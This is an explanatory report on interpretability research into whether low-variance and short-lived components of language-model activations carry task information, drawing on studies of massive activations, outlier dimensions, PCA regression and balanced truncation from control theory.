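# Whether transient, low-energy components of neural activations carry task-specific information in language models

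## What are low-energy and transient components, and what is claimed about them?

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For every token it computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its activations, and revises that vector layer by layer until it can score each candidate for the next token. In many models, a few directions account for most of the vectors' size and variation, and hundreds or thousands of others account for the small remainder. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model arrives at its outputs, have often started with the large part because it is the easiest to see. They can safely leave out the remainder, and the parts that change quickly, only if those carry no information that the task being studied needs.

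### The residual stream and the readout

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe them by way of the residual stream, the vector h that the model keeps for each token. A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block (or MLP) transforms the vector at a single token. Both add their output to the stream:

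h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Addition erases nothing by itself. What an early layer has written stays in the stream until a later block adds its opposite.

In modern models, a normalisation step precedes each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, used in Llama 2, only divides by the root mean square. Both remove the vector's overall length, so the input to a block depends on the proportions between components, and one very large component makes all the others smaller. After the last layer, a linear map called the readout turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each logit is the dot product of h and a fixed vector for that token.

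### Energy and variance

Take a direction v, meaning a vector of length one. The component of h along v has the value v·h. Several directions span a subspace, and the component of h in that subspace is the part of h that those directions can build. The energy of a component is its mean squared size over a set of inputs, and along a single direction it splits in two:

E[(v·h)²] = vᵀΣv + (v·μ)²

Here μ is the average activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, so the first term is the variance of v·h and the second is its squared mean. The formula follows from writing v·h as its mean plus a deviation, then squaring and averaging. The cross term vanishes because the deviations average to zero.

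The two terms can point in opposite directions, as a made-up case with four tokens shows.

| Direction | Values at four tokens | Mean | Variance | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 99, 101, 99, 101 | 100 | 1 | 10,001 |
| b | −10, 10, −10, 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Direction a holds 99% of the energy and 1% of the variance, while direction b holds 1% of the energy and 99% of the variance. A component is low-energy if it holds a small share of the activation's total energy, so b is low-energy. But many published figures are shares of variance only, and b would look dominant in those.

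Real models contain components like a. A few coordinates of the stream take huge, nearly constant values, called massive activations. Setting them to zero severely damages a model, yet Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, deleted the variation along the two highest-variance directions of GPT-2's final layer while barely worsening its predictions. Quemy uses the split above to explain the conflict, arguing that zeroing removes the mean, which the network relies on, while the deletions removed only the variation around it. Quemy infers that both experiments touched the same coordinates because the values along these directions correlate with neither token position nor token frequency, as one would expect of a fixed bias.

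### Counting directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. The directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction. Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that component's share of the total variance. PCA first subtracts the mean, so a component like *a* above nearly disappears from the results.

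The participation ratio condenses the list of eigenvalues into an effective count of active dimensions:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Suppose five directions have variances 90, 5, 3, 1 and 1. The participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, or 10,000 / 8,136 = 1.23. If each variance were 20, the ratio would be 10,000 / 2,000 = 5. A ratio of 1.23 therefore means that one direction has nearly all the variance, but the others can still have some, and in this example they have 10%.

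This measure varies widely between models. Quemy found a final-layer ratio of 1.4 in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and 113 in Pythia-70m, whose stream has only 512. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was 19 at the final layer and 1.02 in the middle of the model. Which components count as small therefore depends on both the model and the layer.

Which components count as low-energy also depends on the inputs. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, set aside the direction of the predicted token and measured the directions along which prompts differ most. Across ten instruction-tuned models, the participation ratio averaged about 4 for prompts with a one-token answer and 13.6 for open-ended prompts. Excluding a single token position can also change the result. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound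 Sparse Autoencoders*, report that the first principal component of a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B holds 97% of the variance, but only 3% when the first token of each text is excluded. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% after the same exclusion.

### Transient across tokens, transient across layers

A transformer's state has a position in the text and a depth in the stack, and a component can be short-lived along either.

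Across tokens, at a fixed layer, the standard tool is autocorrelation. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, shift and scale a layer's activations φ so that their mean is zero and their mean squared length is one, and then average the dot product between positions τ tokens apart:

c(τ) = E[φ(T−τ) · φ(T)]

If the curve drops to zero within a few tokens, the layer's content changes quickly, while a long tail means that some of it persists. In Gemma 2 9B, the tails were longer in deeper layers. But the dot product adds up all components, so the large ones dominate the curve, and a small component could change quickly or persist without visibly affecting it.

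A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned directions, or features. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that learns a separate timescale for each feature. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the slowest features tracked the subject of exam questions most clearly. The effect weakened gradually as the analysis included faster features, with no sharp line between persistent and transient ones.

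*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) tracked each coordinate of the residual stream across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B at a fixed token. Values at consecutive points in the stack correlated at more than 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and more strongly later on. The length of the step from one point to the next also grew, most steeply in the last third of the model. These findings are compatible because the activations grow too, and a longer step can still be a smaller fraction of a longer vector. A component can fade because a later block cancels it, but growth means it can also fade while staying unchanged, as the rest of the activation gets bigger and normalisation reduces the component's share.

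A component's size does not determine whether it is transient in either sense. The dominant component in Llama-3.1-8B is very large but very brief across tokens, because it sits almost entirely on the first one. A component with the value 0.5 at every token of a French text and −0.5 at every token of an English one would be small and persistent. Brief components can still have low energy because energy is averaged over tokens. For example, a component that reaches 10 at one token in a thousand and is zero elsewhere has an energy of 0.1, a tenth of that of a component fixed at 1. It would rank as minor by this average even if it dominated the one token where it mattered.

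### Present, used, specific

Claims about small components come in three strengths, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations and tested on new examples. Information can be present in this sense even when it accounts for little of the activation variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the share of variance along the direction found by a truth probe on each of nine tasks. The share was between 0.49% and 1.12% on five tasks and 29.3% on another, so the same kind of information can account for very little of the variance in one data set and a large part of it in another. These results don't show whether the model uses the information.

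To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on the component. Ablation means removing a component, or replacing it with its average, and measuring the change in output. Patching means replacing the component with its value from another input. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) adopt a standard from the philosophy of neuroscience that combines both claims. A pattern of activity counts as a representation if the content can be reliably decoded from it and changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way.

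The two tests can disagree about the same tokens. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) studied prompts that convey a task through examples. A decoder could tell which of 14 tasks was under way throughout the prompt, but moving a token's activation into a prompt without examples restored the task only if the activation came from certain key tokens. The transferable form of the task was therefore transient. However, a failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may use information at a token in combination with other tokens, which a single patch would miss.

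The strongest claim is that the information is specific to a task, or to one answer within it. Supporting this claim requires an intervention that changes that task or answer and leaves others intact. If removing a component damages all text equally, the model uses the component, but perhaps for something that all text requires. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing specificity in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They study a set of directions in Claude models, called the J-space, each of which tends on average to make the model produce a particular word now or later. The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the activation variance. Suppressing it leaves the model able to write fluently but impairs more complex internal reasoning, so the damage is selective, though only between broad kinds of task.

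In a more specific experiment, the experimenters told the model to think of, say, a sport, swapped one concept for another inside the activations, and checked whether the new concept rose into the five most likely answers. Swapping the J-space part of the concepts worked in 59% of trials and swapping the rest worked in 5%, although the J-space part typically holds only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. Every perturbation was rescaled to the same magnitude, so the result shows that changes in the J-space direction can strongly affect the model's answers, but not that the component does so at its natural size.

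### Noise or hidden signal

Researchers have two opposing expectations about low-energy components. The first is that they are mostly noise or interference. Many researchers think a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. If so, the features' directions must overlap, and an active feature leaves faint traces along the directions of other features. These traces would look like low-energy components but carry no information of their own.

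Several findings fit this expectation. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components account for 40–90% of the variability in streams about 5,000 dimensions wide, and suggests that a low-dimensional subspace may be enough to describe the models. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) removed principal components from LLaMA-7B-Chat as it answered multiple-choice questions. The first component mainly governed the format of the response, the second and third helped draw the conclusion from the reasoning, and the fourth through tenth had minimal influence. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how much feed-forward blocks shrink what is already in the stream. At the tenth block, the gain was about −0.08 along dominant directions, −0.19 along vectors for meaningful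 concepts, and −0.34 along random, low-variance directions.

I would not stretch these results far.

The tenth of 4,096 components still ranks near the top, so removing it reveals little about the thousands below it. The 30 components account for 40–90% of the variance, which leaves 10–60% outside them.

The opposite expectation is that small components hold signal that an analysis will miss if it ranks components by variance. The clearest demonstration comes from a small network, not a language model, which Lampinen and colleagues trained to compute two yes-or-no properties of its input, one simple and one complex. The network learned both perfectly, but the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the complex one for about 5%. A plot of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the simple property and almost nothing for the complex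 one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), an earlier paper on the same line of experiments, speculates that the most complex signals in brains may also be in the low-variance components.

Summary scores can hide the same gap. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the activation variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. This shows only that the usual score does not reveal how well the autoencoders capture the remaining variance, which could still be noise.

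*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) tested whether GPT-2 uses its low-variance components by removing them. It kept only the top 64 principal components of the residual stream in blocks 3 to 8, which hold about 99% of the variance, and perplexity rose to 524. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between; Quemy, in a separate set-up, measured 29.3 for the intact model. The paper explains that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by its sensitivity, the change in output per unit of change along it, but PCA ignores sensitivity. Quemy's test of sensitivity in GPT-2 is consistent with this explanation. Shifting activations by the same distance changed the output distribution about five times less along the eight top-variance directions than along random ones. Both experiments measured next-token prediction on general text, so they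 support the claim that the model uses its low-variance components but do not show whether any of them is specific to a task.

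## Why do a few directions dominate, and what do they carry?

A few directions can dominate the residual stream because all tokens share a large value along one direction, a few coordinates take extreme values, or successive layers keep adding to what is already there. These causes overlap. Whether the dominant directions carry task information depends on whether their large values vary with the input, because a component that is nearly the same for every input cannot distinguish one task from another, however much energy it has.

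### The shared mean

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces the first of these causes back to 2018, when Mu and Viswanath found that trained word vectors share a large mean and a few top principal components that reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning. Removing both improved results on downstream tasks. The imbalance varies greatly among current models. Of six large ones, GPT-OSS-120B had token embeddings spread about 60 times more unevenly across directions than those of the next most uneven model.

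The mean stands out early in training. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) compared a model's first layer after 10,000 and 170,000 training steps. At both points, the mean vector lined up most closely with the direction of greatest energy, and most tokens had values of the same sign along that direction. The pattern was stronger at the later point.

A large shared mean distorts cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two activation vectors are. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For example, two tokens with activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 because they share the large first coordinate, even though they have opposite values on the second.

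cos = (10·10 − 1·1) / (√101 · √101) = 99 / 101 = 0.98

Subtracting the shared part, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. If the second coordinate encodes the answer to a yes-or-no question, the cosine before subtraction is close to 1 even though the answers are opposite.

The average cosine also gives the mean's share of the energy. Scale every activation to length one, so that the total energy is 1, and draw two of them, u and u′, independently:

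E[u·u′] = E[u]·E[u′] = ‖E[u]‖²

The right-hand side is the squared length of the mean. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured this average for random pairs in multilingual models, at the layer where each model's languages have most in common. The average was 0.86 in BLOOM-560M and as high as 0.99 in several other models. By the formula, an average of 0.99 leaves 1% of the scaled energy for all the differences between inputs.

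The distortion matters less when only the ranking of similarities counts. In the same comparison, subtracting the mean changed a score based on nearest neighbours by 0.003 on average across 21 models.

Subtracting the mean doesn't help if the large coordinate varies. The activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1) agree on the second coordinate but have a cosine of −0.98, and if the first coordinate averages zero over all inputs, subtracting its mean changes nothing. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would reduce the effect. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calls coordinates that dominate similarity rogue dimensions. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, while pairs in other positions averaged 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. The rogue dimensions were especially sensitive to the first position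 and to full stops, so some of the apparent similarity came from position and punctuation.

### Massive activations

The largest individual values are called massive activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) loosely define them as values above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the layer's median activation. They found these values in the same few coordinates for every text, and at only a few tokens.

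| Model | Largest value | Median | Where the massive values occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | First token; first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | First token; punctuation; some words such as "and" and "of" |

In the Llama 2 7B example, four of about 40,000 values were massive. Those four would hold about 96% of the energy even if every other value were as large as its reported rank allows.

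One such token can dominate the energy of a whole text. Queipo-de Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, give a lower bound that takes only a few steps to derive. Let M be the squared length of the massive token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the fraction of R that lies along the massive token's direction. That direction then holds M + αR, and the strongest direction in the text must hold at least as much:

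share of the strongest direction ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R) = (c + α) / (c + 1), where c = M/R

With c = 50 and α = 0, one direction holds at least 50/51, or 98%, of the energy, even though only the massive token has any component along it. Subtracting the average over tokens does not remove this direction, because only the massive token is far from the average. This is why leaving out the first token changed the leading principal component in Llama-3.1-8B so much.

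Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how the values arise. Llama's feed-forward block computes two linear functions of its normalised input, passes one of them through a gating function and multiplies the two together. For the tokens in question the gate passes its input through almost unchanged, so the output is close to a product of two linear functions. Along an affected coordinate k it is roughly

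output_k ≈ λ_k (s·h̃)²

where h̃ is the normalised input, λ_k is a large constant and s is a direction that all the affected coordinates have nearly in common. A token whose vector points along s therefore sets off all these coordinates at once, in fixed proportions, and doubling its alignment with s quadruples the output.

The first token's activation reliably points in that direction. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the fourth block introduces the large values and the 62nd cancels them. The blocks in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to these coordinates.

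Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the same event in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. There, the normalisation step before the feed-forward block also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The first token's activation is concentrated on coordinates with large weights, so this step enlarges it much more than the other tokens' activations. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further. Across the models they examined, the affected tokens' activation values rose several hundredfold from one layer to the next. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so the first token differs from text to text, yet after layer 7 its vector pointed in almost the same direction for every input they tried.

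### Growth over depth

Most tokens never acquire massive activations, and their vectors lengthen more gradually. If k blocks each add a vector of the same length, the length of the sum grows as √k when the vectors are at right angles to one another and as k when they all point the same way. Fernando and Guitchounts found that most coordinates of the last token's vector in Llama 3.1 8B start out small, tend to keep their sign and grow through the layers. This suggests that later blocks partly reinforce what is already there, and so strengthen some directions more than others.

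As the activation vector grows across layers, an unchanged component's share of its energy can fall steeply. A component of length 1 holds 1% of the energy when the whole vector has length 10, but only 0.01% when the vector has length 100. A small share in a late layer therefore does not indicate when the model last used the component.

### Large constants that serve attention and normalisation

The values of massive activations barely depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so the squared mean accounts for 99.7% of its energy. Sun, Chen and colleagues intervened on these values in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages left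 perplexity at 5.47 and changed accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm either. The model depends on these values being large, but its performance on these tests did not depend on how they vary between texts, and only that variation could carry task information.

Their main known use is in attention. An attention head compares the current token with keys computed from earlier tokens, and a function called softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. A head with nothing useful to retrieve must still assign this weight to some token. Normalising a token with massive activations shrinks its other coordinates almost to nothing, so its vector, and therefore its key, is nearly the same in every text. Many heads put their spare weight on this token, which researchers call an attention sink.

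But models can form attention sinks without massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with an extra normalisation step at the output of each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520. Sinks remained almost as common, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) also cites a modified softmax that removes the sink but leaves the massive activations in place.

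Trained models also vary in how much they depend on the fixed vector. Shi and colleagues masked coordinates of the first token's input to attention, from layer 7 onwards, in fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B. In a version tuned to follow instructions, masking the 10% of coordinates with the largest normalisation weights raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 53.8% to 54.3%, while masking all of them cut it to 27.7%. In a version tuned on maths, masking all coordinates left accuracy on the school-level problems of GSM8K at 20.9%, against 20.3% without masking, and lowered it on the harder Math500 from 43.0% to 38.3%. Removing the first token's vector therefore hurts some tasks more than others, even though the vector may hardly change from text to text. This makes unequal damage from an ablation weak evidence that the ablated component holds task information.

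Outlier dimensions are coordinates that are unusually large or variable across many tokens, not just the first. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found them even in models without massive activations. In Qwen3-Next, no value in the residual stream exceeded 38.5, but one coordinate was consistently the largest across tokens. They argue that such coordinates control the scale of the others through RMSNorm. A coordinate with three times the combined energy of the others halves their values after normalization.

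The learned weights then remove most of the outlier. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, the weight for the outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004, while most weights stayed close to 1. A coordinate can therefore hold much of the stream's energy but make up little of the next block's input.

Qiu and colleagues tested this account by training models with 2 billion parameters. Capping activations at 100 made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. In models that already had gates in their attention blocks, they also added a small gate after each normalisation step, which let the network rescale its activations directly. This reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. The rescaling therefore seems to matter more for training than the outliers themselves.

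The evidence is mixed on whether it always needs even that. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, replacing normalisation with a function that treats each coordinate separately, so that one coordinate cannot rescale the others, raised the loss by 0.259. Sun, Canziani and colleagues made a similar replacement in their larger models and found no loss of quality. The two groups used different training set-ups, and Qiu and colleagues' version converged only at a much lower learning rate.

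Large constants can also affect the readout. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a finding that outlier dimensions in the last layer add a constant amount to the logits of frequent tokens, which is useful for nearly all text rather than for a specific task.

### Outlier dimensions that hold task knowledge

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) disabled a few outlier dimensions in six models of the BERT family by changing less than 0.0001% of the parameters, and performance dropped significantly. The effect varied in four other models, including GPT-2. The paper attributes the outliers to large scaling factors and biases in the same dimension throughout the model. The drop in performance shows that the models use these dimensions, but not that the dimensions carry task information. Losing a constant can do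 as much damage as losing task information, as the experiments that zeroed massive activations showed.

In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) tested whether a single coordinate carries task information. They fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. For each model, they took the coordinate with the highest variance and classified new examples by whether its value was above or below a threshold.

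| Fine-tuned model | Average accuracy, full model | Average accuracy, one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

The dominant coordinate was nearly enough on its own for classification in GPT-2, but not in BERT. On one task, though, BERT's fifth-largest outlier alone came within 0.56% of the full model's accuracy. Coordinates with higher variance also tended to classify better, which counts against a general rule that task information sits in small components.

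A threshold is a very simple probe, so the accuracies show that the activations contain information about the labels, but not that the model uses it. Fine-tuning also trains a model to separate the two labels, which may have increased the variance along whichever coordinates separate them. The results may not hold for a general-purpose model that has not been trained on the task.

Much of the conflict with the evidence for constants arises because the studies measured different coordinates and different models. Sun, Chen and colleagues identified 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which contained massive activations. The two can overlap in other models, though. In Qwen3-235B, one coordinate is large at most tokens and exceeds 1,000 at the first. Variance also differs between models. After fine-tuning, the most variable coordinate had an average variance of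 3,512 in GPT-2 and 4.87 in BERT.

The same coordinate can set the scale for normalisation through its mean and carry a label through its deviations from that mean. Rudman and colleagues set their threshold relative to the mean, so they measured only the deviations. The experiment on massive activations removed the deviations and kept the mean. Replacing the dominant coordinate in a fine-tuned GPT-2 with that coordinate's mean would show whether the model relies on the label stored there or has another copy elsewhere.

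### Harder inputs concentrate the energy further

The division between large and small components also shifts with the difficulty of the input. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied the last layer's activation at the final token of the prompt. Their main measure, Top-k Energy, is the share of the squared size held by the largest k% of coordinates:

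S(h) = (sum of h_i² over the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of h_i² over all coordinates)

A higher share means a sparser activation, with more of its energy in fewer coordinates. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share and two related measures each had a correlation above 0.89 in absolute value with the five difficulty levels of the MATH-500 problem set. In Qwen2.5-3B, a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training raised the share of the top 10% of coordinates by about 0.05 compared with a truthful passage. Adding wrong answer options or lengthening the context also made the last layer's activations sparser, but context length had little effect on the middle layers.

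Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is clear for averages but noisy for individual questions. They report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ from a sample of 10,000 problems, but in a sample that large, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a value. At that correlation, difficulty would account for only about 5% of the variation between problems. Using sparsity to choose worked examples for the prompt raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 76.6%, compared with 75.2% for an existing selection method, a difference of seven problems out of 500.

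Jin and colleagues think that training gradually spreads familiar patterns over more coordinates, and that this process is incomplete for unfamiliar ones. To test this, they trained small transformers on artificial facts linked by logical rules. In the largest model, the share of energy held by the top 5% of coordinates rose from 27.5% at the start to about 32% after about 1,300 steps, then fell to 28% after 5,000. Accuracy stayed high as the share fell. Harder questions gave sparser activations only in this model, and the difference was small. At 1,500 steps, the top 10% of coordinates held 46.4% of the energy for memorised facts and 47.0% for the hardest questions.

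The main difficulty in using the score to separate high-energy from low-energy components is that it is a ratio, so a change in either group can raise it. Suppose the largest tenth of the coordinates holds 50 of 100 units of energy. Its share rises to 55% if those coordinates grow to 61 units, but also if they stay the same and the remainder shrinks to 41. In the second case, the difference between easy and hard inputs lies entirely in the small coordinates. The score also uses each input's own largest coordinates and does not subtract the mean, so part of the top share may come from the constants described above.

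A cut-off that leaves 10% of the energy in the remainder on easy questions will therefore leave a different share on hard ones. If removing the remainder harms the two sets differently, the cause may be the amount of energy removed rather than the task. Estimating the split separately for each set would equalise the shares, but it could change which coordinates count as small. A fair comparison has to report both the share of energy removed and the coordinates removed for each set.

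## How could a component with little energy decide the output?

A component with little energy can decide the output if the rest of the model responds strongly to it. In the simplest case, the readout, each logit is a weighted sum of components, so a small component with a large weight can contribute more than a large component with a small weight. Statisticians and control engineers encountered the same problem long before language models existed, and much of their mathematics applies here.

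### Variance times squared sensitivity

Let f be an output, such as a logit, and let μ be the average activation. Close to μ, a smooth f is nearly a straight-line function:

f(h) ≈ f(μ) + g·(h − μ)

Here g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which f changes along each direction. Only the last term varies between inputs, and its variance is gᵀΣg. The principal components v₁, v₂ and so on are uncorrelated, so along them this variance splits into one term per component:

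Var(f) ≈ λ₁(g·v₁)² + λ₂(g·v₂)² + …

Each component contributes its variance λ multiplied by the square of its sensitivity, g·v. PCA ranks components by λ alone, so its ranking can be wrong whenever sensitivities differ. Suppose a logit depends on two uncorrelated directions:

| Direction | Standard deviation | Variance | Weight in the logit | Contribution to the logit's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
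| A | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | (100 × 0.01)² = 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | (1 × 5)² = 25 |

If activations along both directions average zero, A has 10,000 times the energy of the other direction. Keeping only A preserves 99.99% of the activation variance but only 4% of the logit's variance.

*Variance Is Not Importance* uses the formula variance times sensitivity. Unless "sensitivity" already means a squared effect, this formula gives 100 for A and 5 for B, which is the wrong order.

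The choice of output f also matters. A component that raises every logit by 50 doesn't change the model's probabilities, because the softmax that produces them depends only on differences between logits. For a choice between two tokens, the relevant output is therefore the difference between their logits, and the relevant weight is the difference between their readout weights. Even then, a large product shows only that the component affects the output, not that it carries task information.

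### Low-variance predictors in statistics

Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, collected four cases in which principal components with small variance were useful predictors. The paper objected to a rule that had spread through the statistics literature, which was to replace predictors with their principal components and discard those with small variance. Two well-known statisticians had defended the rule on the grounds that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean".

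| Subject of the regression | Number of predictors | Useful low-variance component | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 9 | Eighth | 0.06% |
| Date of monsoon onset | 10 | Tenth | Under 1% |
| Economics | 6 | Fourth and fifth | 0.25% and 0.04% |
| Height of the cloud base | 3 | Last | 0.4% |

In the cloud-base case, surface temperature and dewpoint (the temperature at which the air would be saturated) rise and fall together, so their difference varies much less than their sum. But that difference measures humidity, on which the height of the clouds depends. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, the last component was roughly this difference, and it was easily the best predictor.

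If two variables have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, their principal components are their scaled sum, with variance σ²(1 + ρ), and their scaled difference, with variance σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.99, the difference accounts for 0.5% of the total variance. Any quantity that depends on the difference between two strongly correlated signals therefore lies in a low-variance component.

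Jolliffe also mentions two older data sets in which, according to the original analyses, only the large components were useful. His cases show that discarding small components is unsafe, but they don't show that small components usually matter. They also concern whether a component contains predictive information, not whether a trained model uses it. A statistician chooses the regression weights after seeing the data, but a trained language model's weights are fixed, and a predictive component affects its output only if later layers use it.

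Classification has its own version of the result. Take prompts whose answer is yes and prompts whose answer is no, let Δμ be the difference between their mean activations, and let Σ now stand for the covariance within each class. Along a direction w, the means are w·Δμ apart and the standard deviation within a class is √(wᵀΣw). The ratio of the two is greatest along the discriminant direction:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

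Multiplying the difference between the class means, Δμ, by Σ⁻¹ divides each of its principal components by the variance along that component, λᵢ. The square of the best achievable separation is the sum of (Δμᵢ)²/λᵢ over the components. If the class means differ by 10 along a direction with a standard deviation of 100, and by 2 along one with a standard deviation of 1, the two terms are 0.01 and 4, so nearly all the separation comes from the low-variance direction. The plain difference of means, (10, 2), points mostly along the high-variance direction. Projected onto (10, 2), the classes are only 0.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.0 along the discriminant direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ.

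Whitening has the same effect in two steps. It first divides every component by its standard deviation, which turns the difference of means into (0.1, 2). The plain difference of means is then the right direction. But whitening also enlarges components that contain only noise, and an analyst with few samples will estimate the smallest variances badly.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting and steering concepts in a recent benchmark, and that it generally lags behind simple supervised methods. This would make sense if concepts often lie outside the top components, but supervised methods also benefit from seeing the labels.

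### Energy and influence in control theory

Control engineers often need a small model that imitates a large system, and have to decide which parts to drop. Rowley (2025), in *Covariance balancing model reduction*, gives an example with three states, an input u and an output y:

x₁′ = −x₁ + 100x₃ + u

x₂′ = −2x₂ + 100x₃ + u

x₃′ = −5x₃ + u

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

The dash marks a rate of change. A sharp push from u sets each state to 1. x₃ then shrinks faster than the other two would on their own, but while it lasts it adds to the rates of change of both, with a weight of 100. Solving the equations shows that the output climbs from 3 to about 25 before it decays, although x₃ accounts for about 0.04% of the energy over the whole run. If x₃ is zero from the start, the output begins at 2 and only falls. Rowley found that the top two principal components hold 99.97% of the energy but still make a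 poor model.

Balanced truncation considers both a state's energy and its influence on the output. One matrix measures how strongly the input excites each state, and another measures how much future output each state produces. The method changes coordinates so that the two matrices are equal and diagonal, then drops the coordinates with the smallest diagonal entries. Rowley's reduced model matched the full model almost perfectly with two balanced coordinates.

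Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the resulting values Hankel singular values and describe them as invariant, meaning that they stay the same under a change of coordinates, whereas energy does not. If a network made a component 100 times larger and every later weight applied to it 100 times smaller, the computation would be identical but the component's energy would be 10,000 times greater. Normalisation complicates this for a transformer, because enlarging one component also shrinks the others. Still, a component's energy depends partly on how training happened to divide the scaling between the weights that produce the component and the weights that use it.

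Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, extended the method to nonlinear systems. They replace the two matrices with averages over samples:

W_x = E[xxᵀ] and W_g = E[∇F ∇Fᵀ]

W_x records the energy of the state x in each direction, and W_g records the squared sensitivity of the outputs F. If the method keeps the part Px of the state and discards the rest, the mean squared error of the best prediction from Px is at most

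C · Tr[W_g (I − P) W_x (I − P)ᵀ]

where C is a constant, equal to 1 in the simplest case. For a single discarded direction v, the trace is (vᵀW_x v)(vᵀW_g v), which is energy times squared sensitivity. A small product therefore guarantees that the loss is small, while a large product guarantees nothing, because the bound is only an upper limit. The theorem also assumes that the states follow a Gaussian distribution, which massive activations plainly do not, though Otto and colleagues expect similar bounds to hold more widely.

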